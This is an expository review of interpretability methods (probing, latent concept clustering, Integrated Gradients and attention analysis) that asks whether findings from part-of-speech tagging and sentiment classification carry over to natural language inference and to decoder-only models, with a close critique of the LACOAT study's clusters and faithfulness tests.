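# Whether interpretability findings from part-of-speech and sentiment tasks transfer to natural language inference and to decoder-only language models

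## What the tasks, models and explanation methods are

Interpretability research tries to explain a language model's output from its intermediate computations. Researchers first tested many of the current methods on models in the BERT family, which began in 2018, and on two fairly simple tasks. These were part-of-speech tagging, which labels words by grammatical category, and sentiment classification, which sorts texts into favourable and unfavourable. Llama, Qwen and most other models behind today's chat assistants have a different, decoder-only architecture, and people use them for tasks that involve more than recognising a word. Natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, is a convenient task for testing methods beyond word recognition because it is still classification with a known right answer, but the answer depends on how two sentences relate. An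 explanation method that works for tagging words in BERT could fail on inference in Llama because of the change in task or the change in model, and the two causes are easy to confuse.

### The three tasks

Part-of-speech (POS) tagging assigns a grammatical category to each word in a sentence. In "Book the room", the tags are verb, determiner and noun. A tagger needs some context, since "Book" is a noun in "Book prices rose", but each label still applies to a single word. For most words the context hardly matters; "the", for example, is a determiner wherever it appears.

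Sentiment classification gives one label to a whole text, and a few words are often enough to identify that label. "A dull script and wooden acting" is a negative film review, and without "dull" and "wooden" nothing negative is left. Individual words can also be misleading, as in "I expected a dull film and was wrong", which is praise.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, the premise "Two children are playing football in a park" entails the hypothesis "Some children are outdoors". The premise "All the children are asleep in their bedrooms" contradicts that hypothesis, and "Two children are playing chess" is neutral because chess can be played indoors or outdoors. The hypothesis is the same in all three cases, so its words alone can't determine the label.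 A model may still learn to guess the label from one sentence if its training data allow it.

The usual datasets are the Penn Treebank for tagging, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) for sentiment and MNLI for inference.

### Encoder and decoder models

All the models here are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, written $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$, is that token's representation at that layer. Layer 0 refers to the initial vectors, which don't yet contain information from other tokens. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model in two sizes, one with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, the other with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024.

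Tokens exchange information through attention. In simplified form, each attention step computes for token $i$ a weighted average

$$\mathbf{u}_i=\sum_{j\in A(i)} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j ,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_j$ comes from the current vector of token $j$, the weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one, and $A(i)$ is the set of positions that token $i$ may draw on. In an encoder model such as BERT, $A(i)$ is the whole input. In a decoder-only model it is token $i$ and everything to its left. Not much else has to differ. Devlin and colleagues describe the smaller BERT and OpenAI's first GPT model as nearly identical in architecture apart from this restriction.

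The restriction already matters for tagging. In a decoder-only model the vector for "Book" at the start of "Book the room" is the same, at every layer, as the vector for "Book" at the start of "Book prices rose", because nothing to its left tells the two apart. Any method that reads the tag off that vector must give the same answer twice and be wrong once. In an encoder the two vectors can differ from the first layer on. (With sentence pairs the same rule keeps the hypothesis out of the premise's vectors, if the premise comes first.)

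The models also differ in how they are trained. A decoder-only model learns to predict the next token. BERT's designers instead hid 15% of the tokens and trained the model to recover them. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text, reasoning that language modelling does not directly capture the relationship between two sentences. BERT was therefore trained on pairs of passages before it was given any NLI data. If the two kinds of model process NLI differently internally, possible causes include the direction of attention and BERT's extra training on pairs.

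To turn BERT into a classifier, one fine-tunes it: one adds a small output layer, the classification head, and trains the whole model further on labelled examples. Every BERT input begins with a special token, [CLS], and a pair of sentences goes in as one sequence with a separator between them. For sentiment and NLI the head reads only the final vector of [CLS], call it $C$, and computes

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top}),$$

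where $W$ has one row of weights per label. For tagging, the head reads each word's own final vector instead. Devlin and colleagues caution that $C$ is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning.

People can fine-tune decoder-only models in the same way, but more often they use zero-shot prompting, in which they write an instruction, append the premise and hypothesis, and take the model's next token as its answer. The prediction comes from the vector of the last prompt token. Comparing a fine-tuned BERT with a prompted Llama therefore changes the attention pattern, the training, the model size and the token position used for the prediction all at once.

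### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a model's representations, without changing the model. The researcher chooses the property and supplies the labels. To probe for part of speech, the researcher runs tagged sentences through the model, collects each word's vector, and trains the probe to predict the tag from the vector. If the probe predicts tags well on new sentences, the vectors contain information about part of speech.

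The best-known result of this kind comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. Older language-processing systems worked in stages, tagging first, then parsing, then working out who did what to whom. Tenney and colleagues asked where in BERT the information for each stage appears. They trained probes for eight labelling tasks, and they froze BERT's weights so that the model could not rearrange its representations to suit the probe. Each probe read a mixture of all layers,

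$$\mathbf{h}_i=\gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}s^{(\ell)}\,\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)},$$

in which the mixing weights $s^{(\ell)}$ sum to one and training sets them along with the probe. A large weight suggests a useful layer. As a second measure they trained a series of probes with access to layers 0 up to $\ell$ and recorded how much the score rose with each added layer.

Both measures put POS first, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Information for the syntactic tasks was concentrated in a few layers, while information for the semantic tasks was spread over most of the network. For two of the semantic tasks, semantic relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to uniform. Individual sentences could break the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labeled "toronto" as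 a place, and labeled it as a team only after they had identified its role in the sentence at a later layer.

At layer 0, before BERT had used any context, 89% of the POS tags were already correct, so for most words the tag can be predicted from the input embedding. NLI has no equivalent. The [CLS] vector at layer 0 is the same for every input, so a probe on it can only predict the same label for every example. The model has to compute any information about the relation between premise and hypothesis in later layers.

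Tenney and colleagues studied only one encoder, and they acknowledged that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it. For example, a model could encode part of speech in every layer without using it to classify a film review.

### Latent concepts

A probe can only find what the researcher thought to look for. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* and clustered BERT's vectors without choosing concepts in advance. They ran 250,000 news sentences through the model, kept the vectors of about 210,000 tokens, and grouped the vectors at each layer into 1,000 clusters. The clustering starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variance within groups. They called a cluster a latent concept if a person could see what its members had in common. Three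 annotators looked at 279 clusters from the last layer and found 243 of them (87%) meaningful.

The team also compared the clusters with existing linguistic categories, a check that did not depend on annotators' impressions. A cluster counted as matching a tag if at least 90% of its tokens carried that tag. POS tags matched the most clusters, with 30% of the 1,000 last-layer clusters matching a tag and 50% when the team merged the tags into nine coarse ones. Capitalisation matched 23%, and no other category matched more than about 10%.

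Part-of-speech tags were more useful for checking BERT's clusters than for describing them. Percentages and sums of money written as decimals were in separate clusters, but both are tagged as cardinal numbers. Of the 174 labels the annotators needed, 152 were semantic (such as sports, places and kinds of celebrity) and one was syntactic.

In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) replaced the annotators with automated matching, which let them cover seven 12-layer transformers. The share of clusters that matched some human-defined category ranged from 44% in XLNet to 72% in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. A higher share does not necessarily mean a better model, since XLNet beats BERT on standard benchmarks but fewer of its clusters matched.

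"Concept" has since taken on a broader meaning. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, adopt Dalvi and colleagues' definition, but most of the work they survey uses one language model to describe another's neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, class probes as "concept-based interpretability" because a probe searches the network for a concept chosen by a human. It is more useful to distinguish methods where the researcher fixes the categories beforehand from methods that derive the categories from the model. Concept methods, in the sense that matters for explaining classifications, are of the second kind. They find groups or directions in the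 representations and then link them to particular predictions.

### Why tagging and sentiment came first

Tagging suited both families of methods for plain practical reasons. Linguists had been tagging corpora by hand for decades, so gold labels existed for single words, and a word's vector is exactly what a probe reads and what a clustering algorithm groups. The expected answer was also known in advance. If a new method could not find nouns in BERT, the method was probably at fault. Where a corpus had no tags, a program could add them. Dalvi and colleagues and Sajjad and colleagues both trained BERT-based taggers on gold data and let them label the news text. (A BERT model thus supplied the tags against which they checked BERT's own clusters. Since the tagger learned from human annotation, the circularity is probably mild.)

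To keep the clustering manageable, Dalvi and colleagues excluded closed-class words, the small fixed set of function words that includes determiners, pronouns and conjunctions. The omission matters little for a map of noun and verb meanings, but it could be a serious problem for inference, because closed-class words such as "some", "every" and "no" often decide whether a hypothesis follows.

Sentiment shares some of tagging's advantages. The gold label applies to the whole sentence, but it is easy to see that "wooden" is a plausible reason for a negative label. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) built on this in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, which tracks latent concepts through fine-tuning. They gave each occurrence of a word its sentence's label, clustered the vectors into 600 groups per layer, and identified the clusters that were at least 95% positive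 or 95% negative. These clusters are called class-based concepts, though the threshold varies between papers, and 90% is also common.

Fine-tuning BERT for part-of-speech (POS) tagging raised the share of clusters that matched a POS tag from at most 23% to about 84%. Fine-tuning for sentiment reduced the share of POS clusters in the last layers to below 5%, and clusters with a clear polarity appeared there. These polar clusters also had some effect on predictions. Placing a word from one of the most polarised clusters before a sentence of the opposite sentiment flipped fine-tuned BERT's prediction 41% to 45% of the time. For ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the rate was 69% to 77%.

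When Durrani and colleagues applied the same clustering to models fine-tuned for MNLI, they found no such clusters. They suggest this is because sentiment models can rely on trigger words, while inference requires modelling how the premise and hypothesis relate. They also suspect their method is part of the reason, since it works on words and may miss concepts that take a whole phrase to express.

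### Faithfulness

Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is whether it makes sense to people, from its faithfulness, which is whether it identifies what the model used. For example, if a model calls a review positive and the explanation highlights "wonderful", most readers will find the explanation convincing, though the model might have responded to the length of the sentence. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider the gap between plausibility and faithfulness wider in language models than in simpler systems.

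Annotators can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but testing whether it is faithful requires changing the part of the representation it points to and checking whether the prediction changes. The label flip rate is the share of predictions that change. For example, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) tested their concept explanations this way in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*. A flip rate means little unless it is compared with the rate from random changes, since large enough random changes also flip predictions.

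Most of the early POS results report either probe accuracy or the share of clusters that match a tag. Both show what BERT's representations contain, but they do not measure faithfulness, so a claim that BERT relies on part of speech for some other task needs separate evidence.

### What it means for a finding to transfer

Sharkey and colleagues observe that nearly all mechanistic work has studied three families of models: convolutional networks for images, BERT-type text models and GPT-type text models. They write that how far the findings hold for other models is "currently a somewhat open question". They distinguish between whether methods transfer and whether conclusions do. With trained probes, the same classifier may also keep working in a new setting.

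A method transfers if it still passes its own tests when someone runs it on a new task or model. For a clustering method, this would mean that people can still interpret the clusters and that interventions on them still change predictions more than random interventions do. The clusters may be quite different from before. Evidence of this kind is limited, partly because researchers tend to use different methods for different architectures. The table of representative studies in Palikhe and colleagues' survey lists probing classifiers for encoder-only and encoder-decoder models, but none for decoder-only models. This gap partly reflects the survey's selection, since people do probe decoder-only models. Still, a reader has to search for studies that apply the same method to both encoder-based and decoder-only models.

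On MNLI, the procedure used by Durrani and colleagues ran but found no class-based clusters. This could reflect the model itself or a limitation of the method, so it is hard to say what failed. The result shows that the vectors of ordinary words do not group by predicted label. The last layer must still contain the inference label, because the classification head computes it from the final [CLS] vector with a single set of weights, which requires those vectors to separate by predicted label.

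For a conclusion to transfer, the same statement must be true of the new model or task, whatever method establishes it. Whether it is true depends largely on what counts as the same mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five respects in which a mechanism might recur across models: what it does, when in training it appears, where in the network it sits, how it connects to other parts, and what region of weight space it occupies. Trott applied this scheme to attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token, a very simple mechanism, in nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of decoder-only models. These heads appeared in all four sizes at around the thousandth training step, after roughly two billion tokens. Their position in the network varied considerably more than their timing.

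"BERT encodes part of speech early" is a claim about position. It holds between the two sizes of BERT, where Tenney and colleagues found each kind of information at about the same relative depth. But position was the less stable property even among Trott's models, which he made as alike as he could, with the same design and training data. A layer number, or even a fraction of the depth, may therefore not carry over from BERT to Llama.

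Carrying over a trained probe is the most demanding and narrowest of these. A linear probe has one weight per label for each number in the vector, so a probe for the smaller BERT has 768 weights per label and cannot run on the larger one, whose vectors are longer. Even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates. Reusing a probe therefore mostly makes sense between tasks within a single model, and only if the tasks' labels can be matched. A POS probe has no output for "entailment", but a probe that separates positive from negative reviews could be run on entailed and contradicted hypotheses to see whether it beats chance. If it does not, and a new probe trained on the NLI data does, then the model represents the inference label along some other direction.

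## One concept method tested on tagging, sentiment and inference

Few teams have run one explanation method on both an easy task and a hard one with the same models. Yu and colleagues did so with Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT), which explains a single prediction by showing a latent concept that the model associates with it. They applied it to POS tagging, sentiment, MNLI and toxicity detection, which means deciding whether a Wikipedia comment is abusive. The models were BERT, RoBERTa (the BERT design trained longer on more text) and XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), all 12-layer encoders fine-tuned separately for each task. They also tried Llama-2, but only on sentiment and toxicity.

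The method transferred from tagging to sentiment and toxicity with little trouble. On MNLI, the results depended on the encoder, from nearly as good as on sentiment to no usable clusters, and the faithfulness test showed a much smaller effect.

### From a prediction to a concept

Many explanation methods highlight the input words that mattered most. Yu and colleagues object that a highlighted word can still be ambiguous. "Trump" may be a verb, a surname or part of a tower's name, and a highlight doesn't show which of these the model picked up. LACOAT instead shows the group of training words, or training sentences, whose representations lie closest to the one being explained. It does this in four steps.

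The first step is the clustering that Dalvi and colleagues introduced. Yu and colleagues ran the training data through the fine-tuned model, dropped words that occurred fewer than five times, and kept 20 random occurrences of each remaining word. For the three tasks with one label per input they also kept every [CLS] vector and treated it as another word. At each step Ward's method merges the two clusters $A$ and $B$ with the lowest cost

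$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_A-\boldsymbol{\mu}_B\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ is the mean of the vectors in $A$. Merging stops at a number of clusters fixed in advance, which was 600 for tagging and toxicity and 400 for sentiment and MNLI.

The number of clusters has no firm rule. Dalvi and colleagues settled on 1,000 because it avoided producing many clusters with over 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five distinct words. Durrani and colleagues tried two standard selection criteria and found no reliable pattern, though their results changed little between 200 and 1,000 clusters. Memory is a harder constraint, as they report that clustering 250,000 vectors of BERT's size takes 400 GB. Yu and colleagues therefore clustered a sample of 9,000 sentence pairs for MNLI, about 2% of the training set, whereas for sentiment they could use all 13,878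 training sentences.

The second step picks the tokens that mattered for the prediction, using Integrated Gradients. This method divides the model's output score among the inputs by gradually scaling them up from a baseline and adding up how strongly the score responds to each. With a baseline of zero, which Yu and colleagues used, token $i$ with vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\sum_k x_{ik}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha \mathbf{x})}{\partial x_{ik}}\,d\alpha ,$$

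where $F$ is the score of the predicted label and $k$ runs over the numbers in the vector. They approximated the integral in 500 steps and kept the top tokens that together made up half of the total attribution.

At the last layer, this step assigns all the attribution to [CLS] when the task is sentiment, toxicity or MNLI, because the classification head reads only the final [CLS] vector and the gradient for every other token is zero. Yu and colleagues concentrate on the last layer because its concepts matched the predictions best. For MNLI, the explanation is therefore in effect a set of training pairs whose [CLS] vectors resemble that of the test pair.

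The third step assigns the selected vector to a cluster. The test sentence was not part of the clustering, so the team trained a logistic regression on the clustered vectors to predict the most probable cluster for each new vector. On held-out vectors it was almost always right at layer 0. At the last layer its accuracy fell to between 84% and 87% for tagging and between 55% and 71% for sentiment, though the correct cluster was still among its top five predictions at least 91% of the time. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to last-layer vectors lying close together, which makes similar clusters hard to distinguish. Many of these errors are probably harmless, since a neighbouring cluster often has the same task label.

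Many of the published MNLI accuracies for this step are unreliable. From layer 2 upwards, all of XLM-R's values match those in its toxicity table to the second decimal. Most of RoBERTa's top-two and top-five values also match the toxicity table. Some are impossible, because at layer 8 the correct cluster is listed as the first guess 94.75% of the time but among the first two guesses only 83.09% of the time. Someone most likely copied columns from one table to the other. BERT's values and RoBERTa's first-guess accuracy (77.56% at the last layer) don't have this problem, but XLM-R has no usable figure for how well new inference examples map to clusters.

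In the fourth step, ChatGPT describes the concept. For a [CLS] cluster, Yu and colleagues gave it the test sentence and five random sentences from the cluster and asked it to summarise the most prominent relation among them. They withheld the prediction and the correct label to avoid steering the answer. For a correctly classified positive review, ChatGPT wrote that the sentences praised different aspects of a film and its actors. For a negative review that BERT misclassified as positive, the cluster contained both praise and complaints, and ChatGPT found no clear relation, which a user could take as a warning about the prediction.

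Their MNLI example is a pair that the model correctly labelled a contradiction. ChatGPT described the pairs in the same cluster as showing "semantic incongruity", which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the model has learned what contradiction is. But ChatGPT can recognise contradictions without help. Its summary is evidence that the cluster consists of contradictory pairs, which a count of the labels would also show, but not of what the model used to group them.

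### Clusters that carry a task label

Nobody has gold-standard concepts to compare the clusters with, so Yu and colleagues counted class-based concepts, with the threshold at 90%. The last layer gave these shares:

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS tagging | 87% | 83% | 86% |
| Sentiment | 78% | 95% | 94% |
| Toxicity | 88% | 99% | 96% |
| MNLI | 0% | 82% | 58% |

The tagging clusters that missed the threshold were often sensible groups of words with different tags. One contained country names and their adjectives, such as "Sweden" and "Swedish".

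The sentiment data favoured a method that works on words. Yu and colleagues built the dataset from film reviews in which annotators had marked the words and phrases that conveyed the opinion. They kept the sentences that contained these marks, which probably excluded most sentences whose polarity came only from their overall meaning. Toxicity also depends heavily on individual words, mainly toxic ones. In a related experiment on hate speech, Durrani and colleagues put words from toxic clusters in front of harmless sentences and flipped BERT's prediction 42% to 65% of the time. Putting words from non-toxic clusters in front of toxic sentences flipped it at most 11% of the time.

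Context has no effect yet at layer 0, so the clusters there roughly measure how well words alone predict the label. For sentiment, 50 of BERT's 400 clusters at this layer were class-based, 49 of them negative. The negative clusters must be groups of words that rarely occur in positive sentences. For MNLI, six were class-based, all neutral. The comparison is not quite fair, because a cluster is less likely to reach 90% by chance with three labels than with two, but the difference is in the expected direction.

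In RoBERTa, class-based clusters also formed in later layers for inference than for sentiment. At layer 9, 352 of the 400 sentiment clusters were class-based, compared with 89 for MNLI. By layer 11 the counts were 378 and 177, and the MNLI count then nearly doubled in the final layer. A study of only the middle layers could easily have concluded that RoBERTa doesn't organise its representations by inference label.

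The share of clusters that are class-based can mislead, however, because it gives the same weight to a cluster that no prediction depends on as to one that thousands depend on. Yu and colleagues also took the most salient vector for each training example and checked whether it belonged to a cluster labelled with the model's prediction. At the last layer, this held for about 99% of sentiment examples in all three encoders. On MNLI, it held for 95% of examples in RoBERTa and 91% in XLM-R, even though only 58% of XLM-R's clusters were class-based. XLM-R's other clusters probably consist mostly of ordinary words, which the classification head doesn't use at that layer.

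The clustering therefore transfers to inference fairly well for RoBERTa and XLM-R, at least for the vector used to make the prediction. BERT is the exception, with 0% on this measure too.

### BERT's missing inference clusters

BERT labelled 84.00% of MNLI pairs correctly, where guessing would give about a third. This makes it hard to believe Yu and colleagues' suggestion that BERT "may not be able to capture the task knowledge" because inference is too complex. Its final [CLS] vectors must hold the label, and Yu and colleagues included those vectors in the clustering. XLM-R scored 84.54%, and a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy can't account for the 58-point gap between the two models in class-based clusters.

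BERT had no labelled clusters at the last layer, so no salient vector could belong to a cluster with the predicted label. The resulting 0% match is not further evidence against BERT.

Clustering can miss information that a model's vectors contain, and this already happens in tagging. Before fine-tuning, most of BERT's clusters matched no POS tag, although probes could predict most tags even at layer 0. A probe is trained to find a direction that separates the labels, whereas Ward clustering groups vectors by their overall distance, to which every direction contributes.

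A classifier can be highly accurate even when the [CLS] vectors don't form clusters by class. Suppose the vectors have 768 coordinates that vary independently with variance 1, and that two labels differ only by a shift of 6 along one coordinate. A classifier that uses this coordinate and cuts halfway between the labels makes about one error in 700. The squared distance between two vectors with the same label averages 1,536, and a difference in label adds only 36. That is less than half the standard deviation of the squared distance across pairs, which is about 78, so the early merges in the clustering would depend little on the label. Real representations are far less uniform, so this example shows only that such a case is possible.

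Mixing [CLS] vectors with ordinary words could have the same effect. Words probably outnumber the 9,000 [CLS] vectors in the MNLI sample. If BERT's [CLS] vectors lie close together compared with the words, Ward's method will merge them all into a few clusters and use the rest of its 400 clusters for words. Those few clusters would mix entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs, even if the labels are well separated within them. Clustering the [CLS] vectors on their own would show whether this happened and would take little compute.

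Some of the general drop on MNLI may also come from the 90% threshold, because the count uses the correct labels, not the model's predictions. If a cluster contained exactly the pairs that a model labels as entailment, and the model were correct on 84% of them, the cluster would count as mixed. Accuracy is usually higher on training examples than on new ones, which reduces this effect, and XLM-R reached the threshold often enough with nearly the same accuracy as BERT. The threshold is therefore a poor explanation of BERT's zero, but it makes comparisons between a task with 95% accuracy and one with 85% somewhat unfair.

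XLM-R's results in two studies show how much depends on such settings. Durrani and colleagues found no sign that its clusters aligned with MNLI labels, while Yu and colleagues, using the same clustering algorithm, found 58% alignment. The earlier study required 95% agreement instead of 90% and used 600 clusters instead of 400. It also considered only clusters with more than five distinct words, which would exclude a cluster made up entirely of [CLS] vectors. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but the last seems the most likely because the inference label has to be represented at [CLS]. Durrani and colleagues proposed a matching procedure that accounts for interactions between concepts in the premise and the hypothesis, but the later result suggests that changing the settings would solve part of the problem more simply.

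### Subtracting a concept from the [CLS] vector

To test faithfulness, Yu and colleagues took the most salient concept $C$ at the last layer for each test example, computed the mean of its vectors, and subtracted this mean from the [CLS] vector before the classification head read it:

$$\mathbf{h}'_{\text{[CLS]}}=\mathbf{h}_{\text{[CLS]}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_C,\qquad \boldsymbol{\mu}_C=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\mathbf{z}\in C}\mathbf{z}.$$

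As a control, they subtracted a random vector instead, averaging the results over five such vectors. They ran the test on RoBERTa, the encoder with the most class-based clusters on each of sentiment, toxicity and MNLI. The last column below is the difference between the two flip rates, in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, concept subtracted | Accuracy, random vector subtracted | Label flip rate, concept | Label flip rate, random | Difference |
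|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 96.09% | 43.98% | 0.14% | 43.84 |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 91.93% | 46.44% | 0.13% | 46.31 |
| MNLI | 87.69% | 82.08% | 88.12% | 8.83% | 0.55% | 8.28 |

Subtracting the concept brought sentiment accuracy close to chance. On MNLI it lowered accuracy by less than six points, and the difference in flip rate was about a fifth of that for sentiment. Yu and colleagues conclude that the concepts are faithful on all three tasks, because even on MNLI they changed many more predictions than random vectors did. They suggest that the effect is smaller on MNLI because the information relevant to inference is spread over several concepts, so removing one leaves enough of it in place.

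The random vectors are a weak control because, in a space with many dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given direction. With RoBERTa's 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the one that separates two labels is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx 0.036$, so subtracting a random vector hardly moves the representation along the direction that separates the labels. By contrast, the mean of a cluster of real [CLS] vectors points in much the same direction as the vector it is subtracted from. The gap between 8.83% and 0.55% therefore shows that the concept is better aligned with the model's decision than random noise is, but the same might be true of almost any average of real representations.

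The subtraction itself also makes large effects easy to obtain when a cluster has a single label. Assume for simplicity that the head is linear, and let $m_i=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i+b$ be the margin by which it prefers the predicted label to a rival label for example $i$. Subtracting the cluster mean changes the margin to $m_i-\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_C$. Averaged over all the members of the cluster, the new margin is

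$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\bigl(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i+b-\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_C\bigr)=b ,$$

since the average of $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i$ is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_C$. What remains on average is the constant $b$, the head's built-in preference between the two labels. If that is small, roughly half of the members should flip, whatever else they have in common. Flip rates of 44% and 46% on the two-label tasks are close to this. They confirm that the clusters carry the predicted label, which the counts of class-based concepts had already established, but they add little evidence that the specific concept on display (complaints about the acting, say) is what the model relied on.

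By the same reasoning, the MNLI flip rate should have been high, because 95% of RoBERTa's salient vectors lay in clusters with the predicted label. The spread of information over several concepts seems unlikely to explain the 8.83% rate on its own, since a cluster's mean includes everything its members share, including all their common evidence for the label. The calculation is only approximate because RoBERTa's usual classification head has an extra nonlinear layer, but this applies equally to sentiment. Perhaps the MNLI clusters contain many ordinary words from pairs with the same label. The mean would then consist largely of vectors that the head never takes as input, and subtracting it could leave the prediction unchanged whether or not the model uses the concept. The low flip rate is therefore weak evidence that inference concepts are less faithful than sentiment concepts.

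Better controls would subtract a different vector. Subtracting the mean of an equally large random set of [CLS] vectors, scaled to the same length, would show how much damage any typical representation does. Subtracting the mean of a different cluster with the same label would be even more informative. If that flipped just as many predictions, the label alone would explain the effect, and there would be no reason to attribute the prediction to the particular concept shown to the user.

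### What people made of the explanations

Yu and colleagues also asked people to judge the explanations, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Three annotators answered five questions about each explanation. In 48 of 50 cases they saw a relation between the input and the concept, and in 44 the concept helped them understand the prediction. The paper mentions 50 samples in one place and 100 in another, but the reported answers add up to 50.

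ChatGPT's descriptions of the clusters did worse. Annotators considered the description accurate in 22 cases and helpful in 17. The model's prediction was correct in 16 of those 17. When the prediction was wrong, ChatGPT usually reported that it could find no relationship. Most annotators counted that against the explanation, though it may be the right answer for a muddled cluster. Agreement between annotators ranged from fair to substantial, depending on the question.

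None of these 50 explanations were about inference. The same answers appear in an earlier version of the paper, in which Yu and colleagues studied only tagging and sentiment.

In a second evaluation, four annotators ranked LACOAT against plain Integrated Gradients and COCKATIEL, another concept-based method, on 100 samples. Yu and colleagues report that LACOAT was as good as or better than the alternatives in 89% of cases on the combined ranking. The presentation favoured LACOAT, since annotators saw its concepts for three layers but each rival's output for only one. The ranking isn't broken down by task, so it can't be used to compare inference with sentiment.

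Yu and colleagues expect explanations of inference to be harder to use. They think tasks with several input sentences may be too abstract to produce clear, distinct concepts, and they acknowledge that people will struggle to connect an MNLI cluster with a prediction, especially when the cluster is shown as a word cloud. Their standard prompt may add to the difficulty. It asks ChatGPT what a list of training examples has in common with the test example, which suits film reviews that all praise the acting. But two contradictory premise-hypothesis pairs may share no topic, wording or structure, since the label depends on how the premise and hypothesis within each pair relate.

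## Attention and word importance on one sentence and on two

Before concept methods, researchers usually explained a prediction by giving each input word an importance score. Attention weights were the easiest scores to get, because the model already computes them. By 2019 several papers had argued that these weights explain little, since changing them hardly changed the output, but most of that evidence came from sentiment and topic classification. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) repeated the tests on tasks with two input texts and got very different results.

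### Altering the attention weights

Vashishth and colleagues sorted tasks into three types: single-sequence tasks with one input text (sentiment and topic classification), pair-sequence tasks with two (NLI and question answering), and generation (English-to-German translation).

Their main models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and updates a running vector. A single attention layer then averages the word vectors, $\mathbf{h}_\alpha=\sum_i \alpha_i\mathbf{h}_i$, and the classifier reads only $\mathbf{h}_\alpha$. The team replaced the weights $\alpha_i$ with equal weights or random ones, either from the start of training or only at test time. They also shuffled the learned weights among the words at test time. Random weights had nearly the same effect as equal ones. The other changes, in points of accuracy (for translation, points of BLEU, a measure of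 overlap with a reference translation), were:

| Task | Dataset | Unaltered score | Equal weights, training and test | Equal weights, test only | Shuffled, test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Sentiment | IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Sentiment | Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Topic | AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| NLI | SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
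| NLI | MNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| Question answering | CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation | Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| Translation | News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Vashishth and colleagues report that using equal attention weights throughout causes an average relative loss of 0.1% on single-sequence tasks and 49.5% on pair tasks. Their own figures give about 0.6% for the single-sequence tasks, but the contrast with pair tasks remains.

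The IMDB and Yelp rows complicate the claim that attention doesn't matter for sentiment. A model trained with equal attention weights did almost as well as the original, so the task doesn't need attention. But the normally trained model lost about six points when its attention weights were changed at test time, so it did use them. Since an explanation should describe the trained model, the test-time figures are the relevant ones.

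The team also asked annotators whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, annotators judged them relevant in 84% of IMDB reviews and 98.5% of examples from bAbI, a set of artificial question-answering tasks. With shuffled weights, the model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly but answered only 24% of the bAbI questions correctly. The annotators didn't look at any NLI examples.

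### A gate on one text and a link between two

Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference by how the models compute the weights. For a single text,

$$\mathbf{u}_i=\tanh(W\mathbf{h}_i+\mathbf{b}),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_i^{\top}\mathbf{c})}{\sum_j\exp(\mathbf{u}_j^{\top}\mathbf{c})},$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned vector that is the same for every input. Apart from the normalisation, a word's weight depends only on that word's own vector. The layer therefore works as a gate, which scales each vector up or down according to its content. In the pair models the weight on a premise word also depends on the final vector of the hypothesis:

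$$\mathbf{u}_i=\tanh(W_1\mathbf{h}^{\text{prem}}_i+W_2\mathbf{h}^{\text{hyp}}_{\text{last}}).$$

Here the weights carry information from one text to the other, and the model can't do without them.

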